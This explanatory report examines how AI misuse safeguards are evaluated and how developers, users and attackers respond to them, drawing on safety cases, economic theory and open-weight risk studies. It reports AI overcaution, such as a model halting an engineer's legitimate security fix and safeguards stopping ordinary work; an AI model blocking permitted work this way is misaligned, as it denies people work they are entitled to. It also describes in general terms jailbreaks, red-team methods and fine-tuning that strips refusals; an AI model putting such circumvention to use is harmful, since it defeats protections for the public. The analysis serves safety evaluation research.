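# Evaluating AI safety mitigations when developers, users and attackers respond to them

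## What a safeguard evaluation measures, and what it holds fixed

A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse to help with a weapon, filtering its answers, and banning an account that keeps asking. Developers test safeguards before they release a model, usually by sending it a collection of harmful requests and counting how many get through. After the release, people react to the safeguards. A developer who trusts the filter may offer the model to more customers, and users may check its answers less. Attackers look for wording that the filter misses, switch to another model, or give up. The harm a safeguard prevents depends on these reactions as well as on the test result, so it can be smaller or larger than the test suggested. In the worst case, the safeguard increases harm overall.

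This mattered less in the first few years of chatbots, because the models could not help much with anything catastrophic. OpenAI wrote in the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy, but that it would soon need reliable safeguards. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated a new model, GPT-6 Astra, as "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged the model fit for release because of the safeguards around it.

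### The safeguards on a deployed model

In refusal training, developers show the model examples of harmful requests and proper refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it refuses reliably. The dangerous knowledge usually stays in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so a clever enough request may still bring it out. A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to give help its safeguards should block, such as rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, so once one person finds it, others can copy it.

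Classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes a typical arrangement for a hypothetical developer. An input classifier reads every request and rejects the harmful ones. If a request passes, the model answers, and an output classifier reads the request and answer together and can block the answer. Both classifiers keep a log. A user who repeatedly sends suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities.

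ChatGPT users who seek material that sexualises children now get a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension, and repeat offenders risk losing their accounts permanently, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Some misuse only shows up across many requests. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that looks for such misuse among business customers whose conversations Anthropic does not keep.

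A ban does little if the banned person can quickly open another account. *Safety checks*, an OpenAI guidance page for businesses that build on its models, asks them to prevent this. Identity checks are the usual remedy. They also make access tiers possible, so a developer can give vetted people abilities that it withholds from the public. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and to more defenders later, and it set a stricter refusal policy for accounts it considers high-risk.

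Most of these measures work only while the developer runs the model. The developer can then screen every request that people send through an app or an API (the interface that other companies' software uses). If the developer publishes the weights instead, anyone can download the model and run it privately, where the developer can't require a classifier or ban an account. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, reports that harmful fine-tuning (a short round of further training) can rapidly undo it, sometimes with just dozens of examples. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, though a user can put some of the missing knowledge back.

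### From a set of requests to a pass or a fail

*Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sets out a five-step process. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. Most published numbers come from the third step, gathering evidence.

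Specialists in the threat write harmful requests that represent the ways a person might try to do damage. They add harmless requests, preferably ones that resemble the harmful ones. XSTest, a widely used set, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. The evaluators send both kinds of request to the protected model and grade its answers, often using other AI models. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026), for instance, used Claude 3.5 and GPT-4 to sort answers into refusals, full compliance and safe partial compliance.

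A safeguard evaluation produces two figures. The block rate is the share of harmful requests that the safeguards stop, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that they block or flag. Neither figure means much alone, since a filter that blocks everything has a perfect block rate, so developers like to report progress on both. For example, OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for Astra reports safer handling of unsafe requests and fewer unnecessary refusals of harmless ones.

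False positives waste people's time. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes how Claude found a security flaw in his own product and then stopped partway through fixing it. To get an exemption, he would have had to wait days and hand over an identity document. This is one angry blog post, but OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes halt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

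A static test uses a fixed list of requests. A harder test uses a red team, which is a group of people or programs engaged to defeat the safeguards so that the developer finds the weaknesses first. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme, the red team earns large sums for success, may try anything, and is timed, so the result is a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. Bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer does not enforce them during the test. Instead, it tells the red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add for each ban.

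Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically work in two stages. They first test a model's capabilities. If the tests show that the model could enable severe harm, the developer applies safeguards, measures how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for release.

A block rate describes only one configuration of safeguards, so it needs careful reading even before anyone outside the laboratory reacts. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several versions of a later OpenAI model on requests to evade the screening of DNA orders. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 100% with production safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the biological classifiers switched off. Testing only the production configuration would have missed how rarely the model itself refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused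 every request with the classifiers off. Layers can also overlap so much that the second adds little, as *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports.

### What stays fixed

Suppose the developer gets all of this right. The block rate then gives a fair estimate of the fixed-usage effect, meaning the change in harm that the safeguard would cause if nobody changed their behaviour. What the public should care about is the net effect, the change in total harm after everyone has responded. To get from the first to the second, one has to ask about the things that an ordinary evaluation holds still:

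- who uses the system, since the test says nothing about whether the model goes to a hundred vetted laboratories or to everyone with a phone;
- how often they use it, and so how many harmful requests arrive in a month;
- what they use it for, which the evaluators settled when they wrote the test set;
- how carefully they use it, including whether they check what it tells them;
- how hard attackers try, which in a static test is usually one attempt per request;
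- which other models an attacker could turn to;
- what the developer releases next, and to whom, on the strength of the result.

Holding these fixed is a sensible way to compare two safeguards. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison is informative because the conditions were meant to be alike, but the 91.5% figure does not measure the share of harm prevented.

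Unlike a static test, the evaluation by Clymer and colleagues lets attackers' effort vary, and they use the result to model the added risk. Their listed assumptions include a fixed number of misuse attempts per year, and attackers who make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, only more slowly. They concede that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose numbers cautious enough to compensate. The AI Security Institute recommends retesting after release because new jailbreaks appear. Retesting detects changes in the attacks, but does not by itself detect a tenfold growth in the number of users.

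Developers, users and attackers can all change the items on the list. Developers decide what to release, to whom and with which abilities. Users, meaning people with ordinary purposes, decide how much to rely on the system and what to do when it blocks them. Attackers want harmful help. A classifier cannot always distinguish users from attackers, as in the example of the engineer with the half-repaired product.

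### One classifier, followed past the test

In an invented example, a classifier blocks 95% of the harmful requests in its test set and 1% of the harmless ones. The model behind it receives 10,000 harmful requests a month and would answer all of them without the classifier. If nobody changes their behaviour, the classifier prevents 9,500 harmful answers and the model still gives 500. If 10 million harmless requests arrive in the same month, the classifier also blocks 100,000 of those, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are harmless.

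The developer responds first. It had released the model only to business customers, but after the classifier blocks 95% of harmful requests in the test, it opens the model to the public. Harmful requests rise fivefold to 50,000, and the model answers 2,500 of them. That is five times the number expected from the test, though still well below the 10,000 it would have answered with no classifier and the narrower release. Harmful requests would have to rise more than twentyfold from their original level to produce more than 10,000 answers. If the public launch depended on the test result, the increase in harmful requests is part of the classifier's effect. If the developer would have launched anyway, the classifier only made the launch safer. Astra looks more like the first case, since OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the protections.

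Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, discussed the general worry that safety work creates a false perception of safety and so leads to earlier deployment. They did not think this was a major concern at the time, because many companies had no credible safety effort that could falsely reassure them, but they advised the field to watch for it later.

Users may also become less careful. Suppose 4,000 answers a month contain a serious mistake that the classifier wasn't designed to catch, such as a wrong drug dose. Users who check their answers notice 90% of these mistakes and miss 400. Then the developer advertises that it screens every answer for safety, and people check less. They now notice only 70% and miss 1,200. The block rate can't show whether the 800 extra missed mistakes are worse than the 9,500 harmful answers that the classifier stopped, because it doesn't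 measure what those answers would have led to.

Attackers try more than once. If every rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 51% chance of succeeding within 14 tries and a 64% chance within 20. Real tries are not independent. Attackers learn from being blocked, which helps them, but some requests may fail in any wording, and an attacker may be banned before the fourteenth try. A safeguard that blocks 95% of requests could still stop a much smaller share of determined attackers.

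Other attackers switch to a different model. If 4,000 of the 9,500 blocked requests get an equally good answer from a model that somebody else released, the classifier has prevented 5,500 harmful answers, though the developer's records still show 9,500. ./techtipsy asserts that criminals already do this, using downloaded models altered so that they no longer refuse, but it offers no evidence on how many do. The other model's quality also matters, because an attacker who has to settle for a weaker one may fail.

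The 95% can also be too pessimistic. Large-scale harm usually takes a long project rather than a single answer, and Clymer and colleagues count only efforts longer than two weeks as misuse attempts. An attacker who needs fifty good answers and has to work hard for each may give up after six. Those six answers count as classifier failures in the test, but they do little or no damage. Other people never start, because they have heard about the bans or refuse to show a passport. If 3,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests disappear for such reasons, 350 get an answer instead of the 500 predicted from the test. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue more generally that making attacks harder or more expensive makes them both less likely and less potent. However, the developer cannot tell from a quiet account whether the attacker has given up or moved to another model.

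## Net risk, equilibrium and the choice of baseline

A formula helps to add up reactions like those to the invented classifier. Total harm over some period is the number of uses (N), times the chance that a use leads to harm (p), times the damage when it does (D):

H = N × p × D

For misuse, a use is an attempt to do harm. For accidents, it is any ordinary conversation that could go wrong.

Other researchers break risk down in similar ways. Hendrycks and Mazeika write it as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, but they use "×" only to show that the factors interact. Clymer and colleagues do multiply the expected number of misuse attempts in a year by the expected damage from a successful attempt and by the chance of success, averaged over the amounts of time that attackers are willing to spend. They hold the other quantities fixed, so a safeguard can reduce harm in their model only by lowering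 the chance of success.

For the net effect, all three factors have to be free to move. Let N₀, p₀ and D₀ be the values before the safeguard, and let p₁ be the lower chance of harm that the safeguard would bring if nobody changed their behaviour. After everyone has reacted, the values are N₂, p₂ and D₂. The total change in harm is then

(N₀p₁D₀ − N₀p₀D₀) + (N₂p₂D₂ − N₀p₁D₀)

The first bracket is the fixed-usage effect and the second is the behavioural response. Dividing the response by the size of the fixed-usage effect gives the offset, the share of the safeguard's benefit that the responses cancel. The hypothetical classifier cut harmful answers from 10,000 a month to 500, and the wider release brought them back to 2,500. The fixed-usage effect was 9,500 fewer answers and the response was 2,000 more, so the offset was 21%. When some attackers gave up instead, the model gave 350 harmful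 answers. The offset was then slightly below zero, because the classifier did better than its test predicted.

The same formula gives a break-even point. If a safeguard cuts harm per use by a share r, use has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − r) to cancel the reduction. For an 80% cut, that factor is 5. A system with 1,000 uses and a 10% chance of harm per use has an expected total of 100 harms. The safeguard lowers the chance to 2%, which leaves 20 harms, and 5,000 uses bring the total back to 100. If use doubles, the total is 40 and the offset is 25%. If use grows sixfold, the total is 120, the offset is 125%, and the safeguard has backfired.

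Weak safeguards are much easier to cancel than strong ones. The break-even factor is 1.25 for a 20% cut, 20 for a 95% cut and 100 for a 99% cut. But several modest responses can combine to cancel a large cut. If the number of uses, the chance of harm and the damage each rise by 71%, harm grows fivefold, which is enough to cancel an 80% cut. New uses may also be more or less risky than the old ones. If a developer extends access from vetted laboratories to anonymous accounts, it may reach break-even well before use has grown fivefold. If the new users mostly want help with homework, use would have to grow by more than that.

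### Four responses that are easy to confuse

| Response | What people do | Term that changes | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk compensation | Take less care because the system seems safer | p rises | Rises |
| Rebound | Use the system more because each use is safer | N rises | Rises |
| Displacement | Take blocked misuse to another model, tool, target or method | N falls here and rises elsewhere | Falls by less than the developer's records show |
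| Deterrence | Abandon misuse as too costly or too risky | N falls | Falls |

A nurse who uses a chatbot to look up drug doses might stop checking its answers because the developer has added a safety filter, which is risk compensation. She might instead keep checking every answer but now ask about all her patients, which is rebound. The additional questions create more chances of an error, but they also give her more help, which a count of harms leaves out.

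A developer can't distinguish displacement from deterrence using only its own records, so the estimate of net harm depends on how far beyond those records the analyst looks. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that AI regulation has the same problem. Companies may move a regulated function to another jurisdiction or pass the risk to their customers, and harm then falls where the regulator is looking and rises elsewhere. The argument is based on the theory of complex systems, so it gives analysts a reason to look for displacement but little basis for estimating its size.

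### Equilibrium and the Lucas critique

One group's response can prompt another's. In an equilibrium, each group's behaviour is its best response to what the others do, so no group has reason to change. A partial-equilibrium analysis models one group's response with the others' behaviour held fixed, while a general-equilibrium analysis models all the groups adjusting to each other.

Suppose a filter drives 4,000 harmful requests a month to a rival model that blocks half of them. A partial analysis stops at the 2,000 harmful answers the rival model then gives. But the rival's developer may notice the abuse and tighten its filter to block 90%, which leaves 400. Or it may decide that its customers like a permissive model and block only 10%, which leaves 3,600. The price of jailbreaking the rival model may change too. A pilot study with a few hundred users would miss these changes, because nobody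 outside the pilot would have reason to react.

Companies' safety policies can also have general-equilibrium effects. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research group GovAI, assesses a 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI concluded that whether the revision does more good than harm depends partly on how other companies react, and worried that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

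Predictions of such reactions can fail when they are based on past data. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time used past behaviour to estimate the parameters of their large models, such as how much people spend out of an extra dollar of income. To compare policies, they kept the parameters fixed and fed in different taxes or rates of inflation. Lucas objected that the parameters reflect decisions people made under the old policy. People decide partly based on what they expect, and a new policy changes what they expect, so it also changes the parameters.

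One of his examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's version, sellers see the price of their own product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They guess that it is partly demand and produce more, so output rises with inflation in the data. But a government can't keep output higher by permanently raising inflation, because sellers come to expect the inflation and stop mistaking it for demand, and output returns to its trend.

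Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over a few quarters, but he thought this was no evidence that they could be used to compare policies. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations as behaviour drifted, which worked while policy stayed roughly the same. Behaviour can also change suddenly. When a government announces a temporary income tax, people know that the loss will end, so they immediately spend a larger share of their remaining income.

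An AI developer could make the same mistake. Suppose its records, collected before it penalised repeated attempts, show that 2% of blocked users try again with a new wording. If it now bans accounts after three blocked requests, some of those users will stop and others will practise on throwaway accounts before using their main one, so the 2% figure may not hold under the new policy.

Keynesian economists later disputed how much of the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s such shifts explained. The critique shows that a relation can break, but not how badly. Lucas thought that economists could forecast responses to a policy if the government announced it as a rule and people understood it. This advice is hard to apply to safeguards because, although a developer can publish its rule for banning accounts, publishing exactly how its classifier works would also help attackers.

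### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Sometimes people respond to the forecast itself. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures. The disease then spreads less than predicted, so the forecast looks wrong in hindsight. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory that treats the data as a function of the deployed model and judges the model on the data that appear after people have acted on its predictions.

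Imagine a developer that forecasts the number of attacks on its model each month and hardens the model in proportion to the forecast. Hardening puts attackers off, so that

attempts = 100 − 0.5 × forecast

The developer forecasts 100 attempts, hardens its defenses, and sees 50. It forecasts 50 for the next month, relaxes its defenses, and sees 75. Then it forecasts 75 and sees 62.5. Each error is half the size of the last and in the opposite direction, so the forecast and the outcome converge to about 66.7. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point stable. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) notes that the data a stable predictor brings about cannot refute its optimality.

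With −1.2 in place of −0.5, forecast and outcome still agree at about 45.5, but repeated forecasting doesn't lead there. Starting from a forecast of 50, the next values are 40, 52, 37.6 and 54.9, and the swings keep growing. Because attempts cannot fall below zero, the developer's forecasts end up alternating between 0 and 100.

Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if ε is smaller than γ/β. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, γ measures how strongly the loss function (the penalty for errors) curves, and β limits how fast its slope can change. For squared error in a one-number forecast, γ and β are equal, so the response has to be smaller than one for one in magnitude, which is why retraining converges at −0.5 but not at −1.2.

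A stable point may not exist if people respond abruptly. In another of their examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower, so the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely. A developer could get caught in a similar loop if it switched a safeguard on when forecast risk rose above a threshold and off when the forecast fell below it.

Stability also differs from optimality. A stable model is the best one for the data it has brought about, while an optimal model has the lowest loss after accounting for its own influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one case, a stable forecaster announces a 75% chance of heads and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecaster announces 83%, which raises the true chance only to 77%. This forecast is exaggerated,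 but its average squared error is slightly lower because the exaggeration makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when the data respond only weakly to the model and the loss function meets some conditions. Otherwise the gap can be serious, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the worst available model.

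The purpose of a safeguard is to reduce harm, and an accurate forecast is useful only as a means to that. If the developer forecasts 66.7 attempts and hardens accordingly, it will see 66.7. If it hardened as though it expected 100, it would see 50, and its forecast would look badly wrong. Whether about 17 fewer attempts are worth the extra hardening depends on what the hardening costs, not on the forecast's accuracy.

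The same theory covers attackers who reword a request to get past a classifier. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, treats adversarial attacks as a case of it. Perdomo and colleagues study a milder version, in which loan applicants adjust their records after a bank deploys its scoring model. The bank's best choice is the model that performs best after applicants adjust, even if another model would fit today's applicants better.

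### One safeguard, three baselines

Net risk is a comparison between the protected model and another situation, called the baseline. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt some serious crime, and the tool they use determines how many succeed.

| Tool | Successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| No AI | 20 |
| Next-best available model, from another developer | 90 |
| New model, unprotected | 100 |
| New model, protected | 30 |

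Compared with the unprotected model, the safeguard prevents 70 of 100 successes. Compared with no AI, the protected model adds 10 successes, while the unprotected one would have added 80. The safeguard looks excellent on both baselines. But if all the attackers can also use the other developer's model and choose whichever works best, they succeed 90 times whether or not the developer releases the protected model. The safeguard then prevents only the 10 extra successes that the unprotected model would have allowed, so it looks nearly useless on this baseline.

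The number of successes the safeguard prevents depends on how many attackers switch. If half switch and the rest stay with the protected model, there are 45 + 15 = 60 successes, and the safeguard prevents 40.

The choice of baseline should depend on the question. An engineer who wants to know whether a classifier works should compare it with the unprotected model. A government asking how much AI has added to a danger should compare against a world without AI, which is also the starting point for Clymer and colleagues' estimate of uplift. A developer asking what its own decision would change today should compare against the next-best model. Developers face a similar choice of baseline when they grade a jailbreak by the capability it adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists further baselines, including human performance, the models of an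 earlier year and the company's own previous model.

### Marginal risk and open weights

The dispute over baselines has been sharpest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging these models by marginal risk, the risk they add beyond closed models and older technology such as web search. Their framework has six steps: naming the threat and the likely attackers, describing the existing risk, describing the existing defences, looking for evidence that open models add to the risk, considering how defences will adapt, and stating the assumptions. The fifth step, on how defences will adapt, brings equilibrium effects into the analysis.

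Kapoor and colleagues examined seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. When they tried the method themselves, they found that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could adapt a model to a particular victim and run it on a phone or laptop. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, but they did so in early 2024 and assumed that better models would not upset the balance between attackers and defenders. That judgement is a poor guide now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity.

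By January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge openness by the marginal risk it adds. OpenAI used this standard that year to decide whether to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imitated an attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained the larger gpt-oss model until it almost never refused, then trained it further on biology and cybersecurity. In biology, the resulting model was generally slightly more capable than existing open models. On outside tests, it scored about 3 to 5 points above a version of DeepSeek's R1 that could browse the web. The researchers concluded that the marginal risk was minimal, and OpenAI released the model.

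The estimate of how much risk gpt-oss added depends heavily on the baseline. Wallace and colleagues did not give rival open models the same hostile training as gpt-oss, so they understated what an attacker could already do. Correcting that would make gpt-oss look even safer. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3, a closed OpenAI model, that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by jailbreaking it. If o3's safeguards worked well in practice, real attackers could get less from it, and gpt-oss added more risk than that comparison suggests.

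Moving baselines are a harder problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each looks acceptable. If every new model adds 5% to the risk from the best one before it, fifteen releases more than double the risk. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) repeat the warning in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, and add that most evaluations still don't compare models with baselines systematically. Yet they recommend the closest scrutiny for open models that exceed the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well below them. Under that rule, a model that needed close scrutiny last year may need little this year, only because the closed models have improved. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this by asking developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend calls for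 a different threshold.

Closed developers compare themselves with rivals too. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks considered risk relative to competitors' models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

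The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. Williams and colleagues doubt that a company can reliably tell how capable a rival's model is or how well its safeguards work. They also point out that the argument suits some harms better than others. An attacker needs only one permissive model, so a second may add little, but each additional careless developer exposes more people to bad medical advice. When one company weakens its safeguards, its model becomes part of everyone else's baseline, which could lead many others to lower their standards.

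### How large would the response have to be?

One objection to relying on equilibrium effects is that nobody can estimate them well, so anyone can use them to support any conclusion. A company that wants to drop an expensive safeguard can say that attackers will only go elsewhere, and a critic who opposes a release can say that the safeguards will make users careless. Paz argues that better metrics and finer risk categories can't solve the underlying problem, because risk arises from how people adapt and is not a fixed property of the system.

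The best reply is to work out how large a response would have to be to reverse the decision, and then ask whether a response of that size is plausible. If a safeguard cuts accidents per use by 80%, use would have to rise fivefold to cancel the benefit. Such a rise is out of the question if the developer sells its system to 40 of a country's 60 hospitals and they already use it for every patient, but almost certain if the developer is about to move from a hundred test users to the general public. The calculation can also put a limit on the effect of a response. In the crime example, displacement could make the safeguard a waste of money, but it could not raise the total above 100 successes, because the other developer's model is less useful to attackers than the first developer's model without the safeguard.

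The same calculation can include the safeguard's downsides. If a share s of the attackers switches, the safeguard in the crime example prevents 70 − 60s successes. Suppose that running it, including blocking some harmless requests, is as bad for society as 25 successful crimes. The safeguard is then worth having if fewer than 75% of attackers switch. Someone who thinks it is pointless because attackers "will go elsewhere" has to argue that more than 75% of them will, which is a more definite claim that other people can check.

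People can still be biased about what is plausible, and the Lucas critique applies to any range they take from old data. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They also warn against too much caution, which raises false alarms and burdens companies needlessly. Even Paz recommends simulating how people might adapt before a rule takes effect, to uncover unintended consequences rather than predict exact outcomes. Break-even reasoning sometimes does not settle the matter. If the evidence suggests that between 40% and 90% of attackers would switch, the 75% threshold falls inside the range, and the developer has to find out how many actually do.

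## How developers respond to safer systems

A developer can respond to a good safeguard by releasing a more capable model, opening it to more people or letting it do more without supervision. One such decision can add more risk than the habits of millions of users. Economists have argued about this kind of response at least since Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety, but most of the work on AI developers is still theoretical.

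The simplest theory comes from the economist Philip Trammell, who in 2024 modelled a developer with no competitors. In his model, safety work can make a catastrophe more likely even though the developer is rational and knows exactly how dangerous its system is.

### One developer without rivals

In Trammell's model, a developer deploys an AI system that either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. Three quantities matter:

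- C is capability, meaning how capable the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. One unit of C is whatever increase gives the developer one more unit of benefit if all goes well. At C = 0, the system is as capable as it can be without posing any risk.
- S is the amount of safety work. People outside the company do this work before the developer chooses C.
- k is how much better the developer considers life without the risky AI than a catastrophe, in the same units as C.

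The probability of survival is

P = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. More capability lowers P and more safety work raises it. The developer gets nothing in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise, so it chooses C to maximise P(C + k). The derivative of this payoff with respect to C is

exp(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S]

which is zero when C + k = S. The developer therefore chooses

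C = S − k

provided that S is greater than k. If S is smaller, the risk isn't worth taking and the developer stays at C = 0, where survival is certain. Above that point, substituting the developer's choice into the survival formula gives

P = exp(−(1 − k/S))

As S grows, k/S shrinks, and P falls towards exp(−1), or about 0.37. So if k is positive, any additional safety work beyond S = k makes the catastrophe more likely.

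Suppose k = 1 and S = 2. The developer chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. Safety researchers then double S to 4. If capability stayed at 1, the chance of survival would rise to 0.78. But the developer moves to C = 3, and it falls to 0.47. The fixed-usage effect was a 17-point cut in the chance of catastrophe, and the developer's response added 31 points, so the offset was about 178%.

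The developer raises C from 1 to 3 because doing so increases its expected payoff. That payoff was 1.21 before the safety work. After the work, it would be 1.56 if the developer kept C at 1, and it is 1.89 at C = 3. Someone who shared the developer's values would not call this a failure. But Trammell assumes that the people doing the safety work care only about survival, and by that standard the outcome is worse than before.

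The size of the offset depends on k. One more unit of capability raises the developer's payoff in the good outcome by a fraction 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1/S. Doubling S halves the second fraction, so the developer adds capability until the first has halved too, which means doubling C + k. If k is zero, C also doubles, the ratio C/S stays the same, and the offset is exactly 100%. If k is positive, C has to more than double, so the offset exceeds 100%. In the example, C tripled as C + k went from 2 to 4. Safety work raises the chance of survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer considers life without AI worse than the catastrophe.

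Trammell likens safety work to better technology for growing carrots. If carrots get cheaper, people may buy so many more of them that they buy fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work reduces how much survival a developer gives up for each unit of capability, so a developer that values capability may pursue so much more of it that it ends up with less survival than before.

### Where the result breaks down

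The developer in the example can always gain more by raising C. The result changes if useful capability has a ceiling. The table compares the developer's choices for k = 1 without a ceiling and with a ceiling of C = 3.

| Safety work (S) | C without a ceiling | Survival | C with a ceiling of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
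| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

Once the developer reaches the ceiling, it can no longer offset further safety gains by taking more risk, so survival improves again. But survival doesn't return to 0.61, its level at S = 2, until S reaches 6. Trammell thinks aviation followed this path. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. After planes became safe enough for ordinary travel, further safety work greatly reduced the crash rate, because an airline gains little from flying recklessly.

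Safety work can also backfire when survival doesn't follow the exponential formula. If survival is 1 − C²/S and k is still 1, raising S from 5 to 16 moves the developer from C = 1 to C = 2, and survival falls from 0.80 to 0.75. The effect depends on whether safety work helps at higher levels of capability than the developer had already chosen. In the exponential case with S = 2 and C = 1, a safeguard that halves the exponent for systems up to C = 1 but does nothing for more capable ones gives the developer no reason to change C, so survival rises to 0.78 with no offset. Trammell suggests making the system that developers were going to deploy anyway much safer, without doing the same for the system they were too worried to deploy. A filter that works only on today's model would be a good candidate, though there are other reasons to work on the most capable systems.

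The developer may also misjudge the safety work. Suppose the work raises S from 2 to 2.5, but the developer believes S is now 4 and so chooses C = 3. Survival then falls to 0.30. If S does rise to 4 and the developer doesn't notice, C stays at 1 and survival is 0.78. So safety work is worth more if developers underrate it. Evaluations that show a developer it has been underestimating the danger can also help, since they lower C without giving the developer a new reason to add capability.

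The developer may also see only some of the dangers. Wei Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) argues that leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while problems they understand remain unsolved. Solving those problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the problems that leaders don't understand. If the numerical example includes a second danger that the developer ignores, with its own survival probability of exp(−C/4), overall survival starts at 0.47. When researchers double S for the visible danger, the developer again moves from C = 1 to C = 3, and overall survival falls to 0.22.

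Several readers of Wei Dai's essay doubted that leaders would delay deployment even for problems they could see. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. If leaders deploy AI despite visible problems, solving those problems wouldn't make them deploy it sooner.

Developers may also be responding to someone else's idea of safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* distinguishes companies that get the most safety for a given loss of usefulness from companies trying to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. Trammell's formula describes the first kind of company much better. A company under public pressure might respond strongly to a safeguard that looks impressive but barely respond to an effective one that is hard to explain.

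Finally, developers need time to respond. Until a more capable system is ready, the safety work lowers risk with no offset, and a study done during that period would find the 0.78 and miss the later 0.47. Trammell expects the offset to be partial in most cases, because of this delay and because gains usually have some limit. He notes that when researchers have measured efforts to make things safer, those efforts have usually helped at least somewhat.

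### Are developers holding back?

A commenter on Trammell's essay objected that developers compensate for added safety only if safety worries were already causing "meaningful restraint". The commenter didn't think developers were holding back in 2024, and thought they might never do so. In the numerical example, a developer with a ceiling of C = 1 is already doing everything it wants at S = 2, so doubling S raises survival from 0.61 to 0.78 with no offsetting increase in C.

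The commenter added that much technical safety work helps developers agree on how large the risks are. This is valuable even when developers are cautious, because the greatest danger then comes from whichever one is least worried and goes ahead. Trammell agreed that developers were showing little restraint at the time, but thought this had a good chance of changing. If a system offered enormous benefits but posed a large risk, developers would have far more reason to hold back, and safety work could lead them to release far more capability.

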